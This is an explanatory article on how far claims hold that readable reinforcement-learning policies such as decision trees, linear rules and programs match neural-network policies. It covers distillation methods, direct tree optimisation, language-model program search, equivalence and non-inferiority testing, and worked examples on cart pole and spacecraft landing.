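# How trustworthy are claims that transparent policies match black-box reinforcement learning performance

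## Transparent policies and how they are made

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network containing thousands or millions of numbers, and a person cannot tell from those numbers why it acts as it does. Such a policy is called a black box. A transparent policy is one that a person can read and follow, such as a small decision tree, a linear formula or a short program. Many researchers have made parity claims, which are reports that a transparent policy performs as well as a black-box one. These claims matter to arguments about safety because, if they are true, people can have a policy they can check without giving up performance.

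### The vocabulary, in one example

Cart pole is a small standard test task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole upright on it. In the widely used version that Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, the agent observes four numbers at each step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earns a reward of 1 for every step. An episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward in one episode, so here it equals the number of steps the episode lasted and cannot exceed 500.

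Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. During training, many algorithms multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, so that nearer rewards count for more.

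The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. V(s) minus Q(s, a) is therefore the expected return the agent loses by departing from its policy once to take action a.

Parity claims often compare transparent policies with black-box policies trained by DQN, PPO or SAC. DQN, from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), trains a network to estimate Q and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), adjusts action probabilities directly and clips its objective to remove the incentive for large policy changes in a single update. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced SAC in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). It maximises the randomness of actions along with the reward, and is common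 where actions are continuous, such as motor torques.

Every cart-pole episode starts from four random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, so a single policy earns different returns in different episodes. Training is also random, because the network starts with random weights and the agent explores by trying random actions. A random seed is the number that fixes these draws, and a training run is one complete training from one seed. Runs of the same algorithm can produce policies of very different quality. Haarnoja and colleagues listed similar performance across seeds as one of SAC's advantages over other algorithms of its type.

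### What a transparent policy looks like

The most common transparent policy is the decision tree. In an axis-aligned tree, as *MAVIPER* (2022) defines it, each internal node compares one observed quantity with a cutoff, and each leaf names an action. For cart pole, a node might test whether the pole's angular velocity exceeds 0.1. An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of several quantities with the cutoff, such as the angle plus half the angular velocity. A linear policy computes one weighted sum per action and takes the action with the highest sum. Where actions are continuous, it uses the sums themselves as the action. Other transparent policies are programs, which some researchers write in a restricted language with a few building blocks chosen for the task and others write in ordinary Python.

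*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints one linear policy in full. Its task is mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine must climb out of a valley. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the car starts at rest between positions −0.6 and −0.4, the goal is at 0.5, the car loses one point per step, and the episode stops after 200 steps. The policy computes a score for each of three actions and takes the action with the highest score.

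| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Accelerate left | 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575 |
| Do not accelerate | −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630 |
| Accelerate right | −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054 |

A reader can calculate the scores by hand. For a car at rest at position −0.5, they are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it accelerates right. If it is rolling left at a speed of 0.02, they become 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it accelerates left. The policy pushes roughly the way the car is already moving, which builds momentum. The arithmetic also shows that at position 0.3, on the slope up to the goal, the car stops accelerating once its speed to the right passes about 0.036, even though each extra step loses a point.

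All of these forms depend on inputs with plain meanings, such as position and velocity. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel would be meaningless to a reader. Kohler and colleagues therefore use versions of video games that list the objects on the screen and their positions. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) likewise gave their Pong policy a symbolic description of the game. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) instead use a neural network to condense the screen into 16 numbers, which they feed to a decision tree, so the readable part still depends on a black box.

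### Distillation from a trained network

Distillation trains a transparent policy, the student, to imitate the actions of a network that already performs well, the teacher. The student learns from labelled examples instead of by trial and error, and good methods for fitting trees to such examples have existed since the 1980s.

The simplest version is behaviour cloning. The researcher records each state the teacher encounters and the action it takes, and the student learns to predict the action from the state. Qian and colleagues do this with 1,000 episodes per task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how the student's mistakes can compound. A first mistake may carry the student into states the teacher never visited, where it has had no examples and errs again. If the student errs in a fraction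 ε of the states the teacher visits, and an episode lasts T steps, it can therefore make as many as T²ε mistakes per episode, rather than about Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples where the student actually goes:

1. The teacher plays, and the researcher fits a first student to its recorded actions.
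2. The student plays. For every state it reaches, the researcher looks up the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. These new examples join all the earlier ones, and the researcher fits a new student to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the student that does best on validation is the result.

Ross and colleagues prove that the total reward of some student in the sequence falls short of the teacher's by at most about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error of the best available student on the collected states, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Where the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. If a pole has fallen, the teacher cannot recover and all the remaining reward is lost, so u can be as large as T and the bound is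 quadratic again.

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER for states of this kind, which they call critical. VIPER follows DAgger's rounds but gives each state a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

with V and Q computed for the teacher. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action in that state. Take two cart-pole states from each of which the teacher would collect 400 more points. In the first the pole is upright, a wrong push is easy to correct, and the weight is close to 0. In the second the pole is about to pass 12 degrees, a wrong push ends the episode, and the weight is close to 400. In each round VIPER draws a new training set from the collected examples, with probabilities in proportion to these weights, and fits a tree to it with CART, a standard method that adds one split at a time. A small tree cannot copy the teacher everywhere, and the weighting spends its few nodes where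 errors are expensive.

The same paper constructs a small example in which one policy agrees with the teacher in nearly all the states it visits but earns nothing, while another disagrees in a sizeable share of states and earns almost the teacher's full return. Any claim that a distilled policy matches its teacher therefore requires measuring the return, even when the rate of agreement is high. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on the lost return for Q-DAgger, the general form of their method, but the bound does not cover decision trees because the proof needs a convex loss function (one where any local minimum is also a global minimum). VIPER, which uses decision trees, keeps the weighting as a heuristic.

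Kohler and colleagues treat all three methods as settings of one algorithm, which is behaviour cloning with a single round, DAgger with several rounds, and Q-DAgger with the weights switched on. They used the weights only with DQN teachers, because PPO computes no Q-function. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the teacher's action probability. DAgger and VIPER need a teacher that researchers can query in any state. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) instead use a fixed set of recorded episodes and fit a linear policy to the teacher's actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

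### Optimising a tree for reward

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues that distillation methods such as VIPER produce a poor policy when a tree cannot approximate the teacher well. A good tree might still exist that plays quite differently from the teacher, but imitation would miss it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, do not have the best trade-off between size and performance.

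The alternative is to train the tree directly on the reward. This is difficult because neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the result responds to a tiny change in each number. A yes-or-no split gives no useful gradient, since moving its cutoff slightly changes nothing until some state crosses it. One solution is a soft tree, which responds smoothly because it sends each state down both branches in varying proportions. After training, researchers convert it into an ordinary tree. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, a 2026 paper on planning bridge maintenance, uses this method and produces an oblique tree with one decision node and two leaves. An agency could add its own rule to such a tree, such as rehabilitating whenever more than 10% of the structure is in the worst condition grade.

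Converting the trained soft tree into the one people read lowers its performance, a drop known as information loss. SYMPOL, the method of *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), keeps a hard axis-aligned tree throughout and optimises it with PPO's objective, so people read the same tree that was trained. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents this as the method's main advantage. The method in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from a single leaf with equal probabilities for all actions and refines the tree on batches of experience. At the end it rounds each leaf to one action, so a small conversion remains.

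*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) uses evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, to produce ordered lists of if-then rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the action, and a fallback applies if none do. The algorithm starts from random lists, then changes cutoffs and actions, adds and removes rules, and combines parts of different lists. It scores each list by its reward minus a penalty for complexity. The user can fix the number of rules beforehand.

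### Programs that a language model writes

Programs are harder to search for than trees because there are so many possible programs. Earlier work kept the search manageable by restricting the language in which programs could be written. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, a 2018 method, first trained a network and then used it to guide a local search among programs in such a language. Large language models can write plausible Python straight away, and researchers now use them for the search.

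In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) give a language model the observation format and the list of actions, and ask for a function that returns an action. The function plays one episode. The model then receives the code, a record of the play and the score, and writes a revision. After 20 episodes the researchers keep the best program. One early program for Pong steered the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The revised policy, which fits on half a page, steered towards where the ball would be five ticks later, calculated as its height plus five times its vertical velocity, and held the paddle still when it was within 4 pixels of that point.

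Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, keep a population of ten programs, and a language model alters and combines the better ones. Their best program for landing a simulated spacecraft fires the main engine if the craft falls faster than 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 in the middle range, or 0.2 near the ground.

Language models are better at writing a program's structure than at choosing its constants. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) replace every number in the generated code with a placeholder and use a numerical optimiser to find the values, usually fewer than 20. Ahmed and colleagues do something similar for simulated robots. The language model proposes 14 quantities, such as forward speed or body pitch, and a random search fits the weights that turn them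 into motor commands. A running robot with six motors needs 84 fitted weights, which makes its policy much harder to follow than the Pong program.

### The claims in recent abstracts

Qian and colleagues write in their abstract of November 2026 that their method "preserves competitive task performance". Two months earlier, Ahmed and colleagues described theirs as "competitive with deep reinforcement learning". Neither abstract quantifies "competitive". Guo and colleagues report that their program succeeds in 70% of landings, against 60% for PPO, but earns a lower average reward. Whether that counts as matching PPO depends on which score is used and how much lower a readable policy can score and still be called competitive.

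## Stating the claim and the loss that would still count as parity

Words such as "matches", "competitive" and "on par" cover several different claims, and evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

### One policy, two policies or two training methods

The most modest claim is that a good transparent policy exists. Ahmed and colleagues make such a claim for Pong when they report the best program from their search, which they call the champion. The revision that produced it raised the score from −8 to +18 in the next episode. They also note that revisions did not always improve the score, but an existence claim needs only one good program, as long as it keeps its score when it plays again.

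Another kind of claim compares two finished policies, such as a particular tree and its teacher network. Both are fixed, so the only randomness comes from the episodes, and researchers can reduce its effect by running more of them. Anyone about to replace that network with that tree needs this kind of claim.

Researchers who propose an algorithm usually want to claim that anyone who runs it can expect a policy as good as the alternative would give. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* concludes that its method is "a competitive algorithm compared to imitation learning algorithms". This claim compares ways of training trees, so it does not establish parity with a network. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a trained agent to one laboratory rat, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed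 to a subspecies. One training run is weak evidence about the algorithm, just as one rat's time through a maze is weak evidence about the subspecies. They also warn against conflating demonstrations, which show what is possible, with scientific studies, which test a hypothesis under controlled conditions, though both are useful.

Extra episodes from the same training run cannot replace extra runs when the claim is about training methods. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated this mistake for image classifiers, where test images correspond to episodes. They computed 95% intervals for the difference between two training methods while treating the trained models as fixed. When training runs varied a lot, only about 53% of the intervals contained the true difference, and averaging over more runs did not help.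 The same intervals are valid for comparing two particular trained models.

### Parity in which score

Most parity claims concern mean return, which can hide rare failures. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, then pruned the trees. On cart pole, their unpruned tree scored 488 ± 59 and its teacher network 500 ± 0, so the tree's mean was 2.4% lower. If ± is the standard deviation over episodes, the tree's score could come from 24 episodes in which the pole stays up for all 500 steps and one in which it falls at step 200. On the same reading, the teacher kept the pole up in every episode. A claim of parity in the worst cases would therefore need its own evidence, such as failure rates, as would a claim of parity in unseen conditions, such as with a heavier pole.

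Averaging over several tasks can also hide differences. In one comparison that Knopov and Shvai reanalysed, two training methods differed by less than 0.006 on average over five test sets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet one method was 0.028 better on one set and 0.012 worse on another, and both gaps exceeded the 0.01 that the study had treated as negligible. If researchers claim parity on every task, each task has to pass its own test. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, because the claim fails if any task fails. They do need a correction if they report only the tasks that passed, because some will pass by luck.

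### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption if the data would be surprising under it, by convention when the p-value is below 0.05. A test can fail to reject because the difference is small, or because the experiment was too small to detect a large one. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators' reported calculation called for 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100, which gave them only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they considered worthwhile was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

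Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect on deaths, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction. Reading the other 19 as evidence of no effect would have been a mistake.

The fewer episodes or training runs reinforcement learning researchers use, the more likely they are to find no significant difference, so treating that result as parity makes parity easier to claim from a weak experiment. Knopov and Shvai report that claims of equal performance often rest on non-significant differences between two or three runs per method.

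Finding no significant difference does not establish parity, even when the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference that mattered. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined this problem at the US Food and Drug Administration, in tests of whether two formulations of a drug deliver the same amount to the blood. Under the "power approach", analysts declared two products equivalent if they found no significant difference and estimated that their test had at least an 80% chance of detecting one that mattered. Schuirmann gives an example in which any difference up to 20 units is acceptable and the study observes a difference of 10. If the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that estimate) is 6, the analysts declare equivalence. If it is 2, they do not, because the difference is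 now statistically significant. A sound procedure should be more willing to declare equivalence in the second case, because the more precise estimate is stronger evidence that the true difference is within the acceptable range.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

The remedy is to require evidence for parity instead of assuming it. Researchers first fix a margin δ, the largest loss they would still count as parity. They then test the hypothesis that the loss is at least δ, and claim parity only if the data reject it.

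Let D be the true mean return of the transparent policy minus that of the black-box policy, and let D̂ be the difference observed in the experiment. The hypotheses of a non-inferiority test are

H₀: D ≤ −δ (too much worse)  
H₁: D > −δ (not worse by as much as the margin).

The test statistic is the distance from the observed difference to the edge of the margin, measured in standard errors:

t₁ = (D̂ + δ) / SE, where SE = √(s_T²/n_T + s_B²/n_B).

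Here s_T and s_B are the standard deviations of the transparent and black-box policies' returns, and n_T and n_B are the numbers of episodes. For a claim about training methods, each training run supplies one score, and s and n are the standard deviation and number of those scores. The researchers declare non-inferiority if t₁ exceeds a critical value c, which is about 1.65 for large samples and somewhat higher for small ones. This value limits the risk of a false declaration to α = 5% when the true loss equals or exceeds the margin.

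An equivalence test also rules out a difference of δ or more in the other direction, with a second statistic,

t₂ = (δ − D̂) / SE.

In Schuirmann's two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure, both test statistics must exceed the critical value c to establish equivalence. *Equivalence Tests*, a 2017 primer by Lakens, points out that dropping one of the two equivalence bounds gives the one-sided test.

An interval estimate leads to the same decisions. A 90% interval runs from D̂ − c × SE to D̂ + c × SE and leaves a 5% risk of error at each end, so it, rather than a 95% interval, corresponds to two tests at the 5% level. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a tutorial on these tests, calls the interval and the p-value "a single decision expressed two ways". The interval is more useful to report because readers who prefer a different margin can apply their own.

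| Position of the 90% interval for D | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above −δ | Non-inferior |
| Entirely between −δ and +δ | Equivalent, and therefore also non-inferior |
| Entirely below −δ | Worse by more than the margin |
| Containing −δ | Non-inferiority undecided |

An interval entirely between −δ and 0 shows a real loss smaller than the margin, so the transparent policy can be reported without contradiction as both significantly worse and non-inferior. If the interval contains −δ, the experiment has not shown that the policy is inferior. As Schuirmann explains, a further study of the same products could still establish equivalence.

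Non-inferiority is usually the right test for a transparent policy, because earning more than the network is not a problem. Equivalence matters when researchers present a tree as a readable account of what the network does. In the discrete-action version of a spacecraft-landing task, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. They suggest that the teacher was overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. Whatever the cause, a tree that scores so much higher than its teacher is a poor guide to the teacher's behaviour, though it may be a good policy.

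Reinforcement learning researchers already use these tests. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) applies TOST to two training methods with 20 runs each, which suits a claim about methods. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) compares robot policies that compute an action in one step with versions that take more steps. Its researchers registered their margin beforehand and classify results as equivalent, different or inconclusive. Researchers could use the same procedure to test a parity claim for a tree or a program.

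### How to justify a margin

A test result means little if the researchers could have picked any margin they liked. Schuirmann says the margin should be set by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!" Knopov and Shvai similarly define it as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In the study they reanalysed, a new training method added complexity, and the researchers judged that a gain below 0.01 would not justify adopting it. But the researchers chose that figure only when they analysed the results, so Knopov and Shvai treat the case as an illustration of their method.

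Medicine has a reporting checklist for noninferiority and equivalence trials, which extends the general CONSORT standard for randomised trials. The EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) describes its 2012 revision. Even so, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a systematic review, found that nearly all trials stated a margin but only about half justified its size. Earlier reviews had found a justification in 30 to 45% of trials.

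The most detailed advice is in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). It strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the results are in, because the researchers could hardly show that the data had not influenced their choice. One way to set a margin beforehand is to preserve part of the established treatment's advantage over a placebo. If earlier trials put this advantage between 10 and 16 points, a margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, of it. This protects patients from a drug that does no better than a placebo, but the agency does not accept it as proof that the loss is tolerable, because losing a large part of a large effect may still do harm.

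In reinforcement learning, a policy that acts at random can take the place of the placebo, and the loss can be measured against the teacher's lead over random play. The more common measure, a percentage of return, depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Ringer and Tokic's teacher for pendulum, a task of balancing a swinging rod, scores −174 over 200 steps, so a 10% margin is 17.4 points. Adding one point to the reward for every step would not change which policies are best or the teacher's lead over random play, but it would raise the teacher's score to 26 and shrink the 10% margin to 2.6 points.

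Neither percentage shows whether the loss matters. A cart-pole policy that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps in four episodes out of five, but drops it at step 250 in the fifth, loses 10% of the return. That may be acceptable in a game but would not be in a machine that carries people. Justifying the margin soundly means identifying the failures like this that it would allow, then arguing that the user could tolerate them.

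A task's "solved" threshold can't replace a parity margin either. Ringer and Tokic set theirs at 1,500 for a simulated walking robot because such a score implies steady forward movement. Their tree scored 1,815, so it learned to walk, but its score was only 46% of the teacher network's 3,917.

*Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the margin as the loss that is acceptable in view of a new treatment's benefits, such as better safety, lower cost or more convenient use. By that definition, people who value a policy they can check may reasonably accept a larger loss in performance. The European Medicines Agency is stricter. It allows a modest loss of efficacy to be weighed against a meaningful advantage elsewhere, but only after the trial has demonstrated that advantage, and it rejects wider margins based on an assumed one. The stricter rule suits transparent policies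 better, because a tree with hundreds of leaves may be too hard to read to justify the loss. Researchers can set the margin on performance alone, test readability separately, and then argue openly that the readability justifies the performance loss.

The agency also warns against choosing a margin because the available sample is large enough to test it. If a feasible experiment cannot rule out a loss that matters, researchers should report that it could not establish parity.

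### A worked example: landing a spacecraft

Ringer and Tokic also distilled a SAC network for the continuous-action version of the landing task, in which the policy sets the engines' thrust. The tree scored 236 ± 96 and the teacher 262 ± 64. They write that "for most environments the performance of learner and teacher is similar", and this task is not among the exceptions they name. They do not define ± or give the number of episodes, so testing their claim requires assumptions.

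The first assumption is that ± is the standard deviation over episodes. The cart-pole result supports it. Returns there lie between 0 and 500, and returns that average 488 cannot have a standard deviation much above 77, so the reported 59 is too large to be the standard error of a mean. The remaining assumptions are that each policy played the same number of episodes, that the episodes were independent, and that 10% of the teacher's return, about 26 points, is the margin. The observed difference is 236 − 262 = −26. With 10 episodes each,

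SE = √(96²/10 + 64²/10) = 36.5.

The critical value for samples of this size is about 1.75, so the 90% interval is −26 ± 64. The table repeats the calculation for larger experiments, assuming the same means and standard deviations.

| Episodes per policy | SE | 90% interval for the difference | p-value for "no difference" | Non-inferior within 26 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 | −90 to +38 | 0.49 | Not shown |
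| 100 | 11.5 | −45 to −7 | 0.03 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | −32 to −20 | below 0.001 | Not shown |

With 10 episodes, the difference is not significant, but that does not show parity, because the data are compatible with a loss of 90 points, about a third of the teacher's return. With 100 episodes, the tree is significantly worse, but the loss could still be well above or well below the margin. Even 1,000 episodes would not settle whether the loss is within the margin, because the observed loss is about as large as the margin, though they would give a more precise estimate of it.

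The 10-episode experiment was also unlikely to succeed from the start, because the tree would have had to outscore its teacher by about 38 points to pass. If the two policies were truly equal and their returns varied as much as these did, each policy would need about 120 episodes for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, and about 170 for equivalence. Simulated episodes like these usually take little compute.

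The margin also matters because this task awards 100 points for a safe landing and deducts 100 for a crash, so a loss of 26 points could mean about one extra crash in every eight attempts. Few users of a real lander would call that parity. Crashes also skew the distribution of returns, so an interval from only 10 episodes is rough. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), where collisions cut episodes short, used a rank-based test for differences in reward for this reason.

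### When many small losses add up

The main part of Ringer and Tokic's study simplifies these trees. Their pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones, and runs the smaller tree to measure its average reward. If the reward has dropped too far, the algorithm splits the batch in half and tries again, so that it keeps only the nodes whose removal would lower the reward too much. Ringer and Tokic accept an edit "only if it passes a non-inferiority test".

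Their formulas describe something weaker. The reward after edit i must reach at least

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ).

R_prev is the average reward before the edit, and Δ is the tolerance, a fixed share of the original tree's reward. Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is a ceiling, equal to the original reward minus Δ, that keeps the requirement from rising after a lucky score. The rule compares one average with a threshold derived from other averages, without using a standard error or interval, so it does not limit the risk of accepting a harmful edit.

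When the tolerance sets the threshold, an edit that truly lowers reward by exactly the tolerance passes about half the time, no matter how many episodes are run. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level would pass the same edit at most one time in twenty. For the landing task, suppose the tolerance is 5% of the tree's reward, or 12 points, and each average comes from 10 episodes with a standard deviation of 96. An edit that truly lowers reward by 30 points would then pass the threshold about one time in three.

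The rule also compares each tree with its immediate predecessor, so small losses can accumulate. With a tolerance of 12 points, five accepted edits can lower the tree's reward by 60 points, or a quarter. In the formula above, the floor eventually stops the decline. However, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix sets the requirement at the lower of the floor and R_prev − Δ, so a single edit can reduce the reward to the floor, and each later edit can reduce it further by up to the tolerance. Ringer and Tokic do not report the tolerance or floor they used.

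Their record of pruning the landing tree shows a long decline followed by a partial recovery.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

By 121 leaves the tree had lost 42% of its starting reward. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can raise the reward by removing overfitted branches, which may explain part of the recovery. Chance could also explain part of it, because with 10 episodes per tree, the standard error of the difference between the 32-leaf and 31-leaf trees would be about 57 points, more than the 38 points that separate them. Someone who picks the 32-leaf tree for its score may therefore be picking a tree whose average was high by chance.

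A stricter procedure would compare every candidate with the original network instead of with the previous tree. It would use one margin for the total loss and accept a candidate only if the whole interval lay above −δ. The total loss after ten successive edits could then be no larger than the loss allowed for one, apart from errors from testing many candidates.

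## Judging beforehand whether parity is plausible

A parity claim needs more evidence when parity seemed unlikely before the experiment. If a decision tree can be any size, parity is almost guaranteed, because a tree with enough leaves can copy any network as closely as one likes. The size needed varied widely among the trees that Bastani and colleagues distilled.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
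|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole, 200-step version | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Anyone can read the first tree, which has one test with two outcomes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that large VIPER trees are explainable only in a weak sense, because a computer can always list the tests that led to an action but a person cannot work through them. Parity is therefore in doubt only for policies small enough to read. For these, a policy that matches the black box has to exist, and training has to find it.

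### Proofs that a good small policy exists

For one family of tasks, a shallow decision tree can be an optimal policy. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) consider an agent that moves one step at a time on a d-dimensional grid and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible while avoiding k box-shaped obstacles. They prove that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree in which each node tests a linear function of the agent's position. The tree's depth is at most a fixed constant times (log k + 2ᵈ).

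In two dimensions the construction works as follows:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The points where lines cross are the "corners", and there are at most (2k + 1)² of them.
2. No obstacle covers only part of a rectangle between neighbouring lines. From any free position, the agent can therefore walk to any corner of its own rectangle without hitting anything.
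3. Some shortest route always runs from the start to one of these corners, and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. This reduces an infinite maze to a finite one, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can compute the distance from each corner to the goal.
4. The tree locates the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones, which takes about log k tests each. It then compares the rectangle's corners, at most four, and picks the one with the shortest total distance to the goal.

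In d dimensions the rectangle becomes a box with up to 2ᵈ corners, which accounts for the second term.

Such a tree need not be readable. With 100 obstacles in two dimensions, the agent's position goes through only about 20 tests, but the theorem limits the tree's depth, not its total size. The lines can cut the maze into as many as 40,000 rectangles, and the construction gives each its own branch, so the tree is more like an indexed lookup table than an explanation of the route. The last few tests also contain precomputed distances, which a reader can check only by solving the maze again.

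The 2ᵈ term is 4 in two dimensions and over a million in twenty, although Mansour and colleagues leave open whether a shallower tree would suffice. Their result also holds if each move has a fixed chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was, but they leave open whether it holds under other kinds of noise. They write that for Go, chess and Atari games, it is unknown how much performance an interpretable policy must give up, and that a good readable policy may exist that nobody has found.

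Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for programs. Their agent crosses a plane divided into polygons, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. If the target is reachable, some optimal program consists of loops of the form "follow these instructions until you reach this edge", and they bound its size. A simpler rule with one action per polygon is not enough, because in one of their examples the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left. They also cite a proof that in three dimensions no algorithm can decide in every case whether the target is reachable, so a modest change to the task can remove the basis for a guarantee.

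For scheduling problems, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) bounds how far the best program of a given depth falls short of the optimum, and the bound shrinks exponentially as the depth grows. The bound applies to the best program that exists, which the method's local search may not find.

### What a size limit costs

If researchers know a task's transition probabilities, they can compute how much performance a size limit sacrifices. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small maze in which each move has a 10% chance of slipping into the wrong neighbouring cell. The optimal policy needs 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 needs 13.3 steps, about 4% more. This tree avoids an awkward staircase of walls and chooses poor moves only when the agent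 slips into it.

Their search tool looks for the best tree up to a chosen depth. They score that tree on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an optimal policy. For a model of a consensus protocol, a tree with 10 internal nodes scored above 0.93 and was about 38 times smaller than a tree that reproduced an optimal policy exactly. For one of the mazes, a tree 25 times smaller than the exact one scored only 0.76. Each search stopped after 20 minutes, so better small trees may exist.

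Andriushchenko and colleagues give three reasons why a small tree can be enough. A good policy may visit few states, many states may offer only one action, or a random choice may do no harm in many states. None of these depends on how large the task looks. In one model with over 300,000 states, the optimal policy was a "tree" that always chooses the same action, with a random choice wherever that action was unavailable.

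They also found tasks where one optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, but the one a standard solver returned does not fit even in a tree of depth 5. Distillation starts from one particular policy, so it can make parity seem to require a larger tree than it does.

### What VIPER's guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove their bound for Q-DAgger, the general form of VIPER. With probability at least 1 − δ, some student in the sequence satisfies

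teacher's return − student's return ≤ Tε + Õ(1).

T is the number of steps in an episode, and Õ(1) is a term that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. ε is the average weighted error that the best student of the chosen form makes on the states collected in training. Suppose that on a 200-step task this student errs in 1% of these states and each error has a weight of 10 points. Then ε is 0.1, and the bound on the loss is 20 points plus the Õ(1) term.

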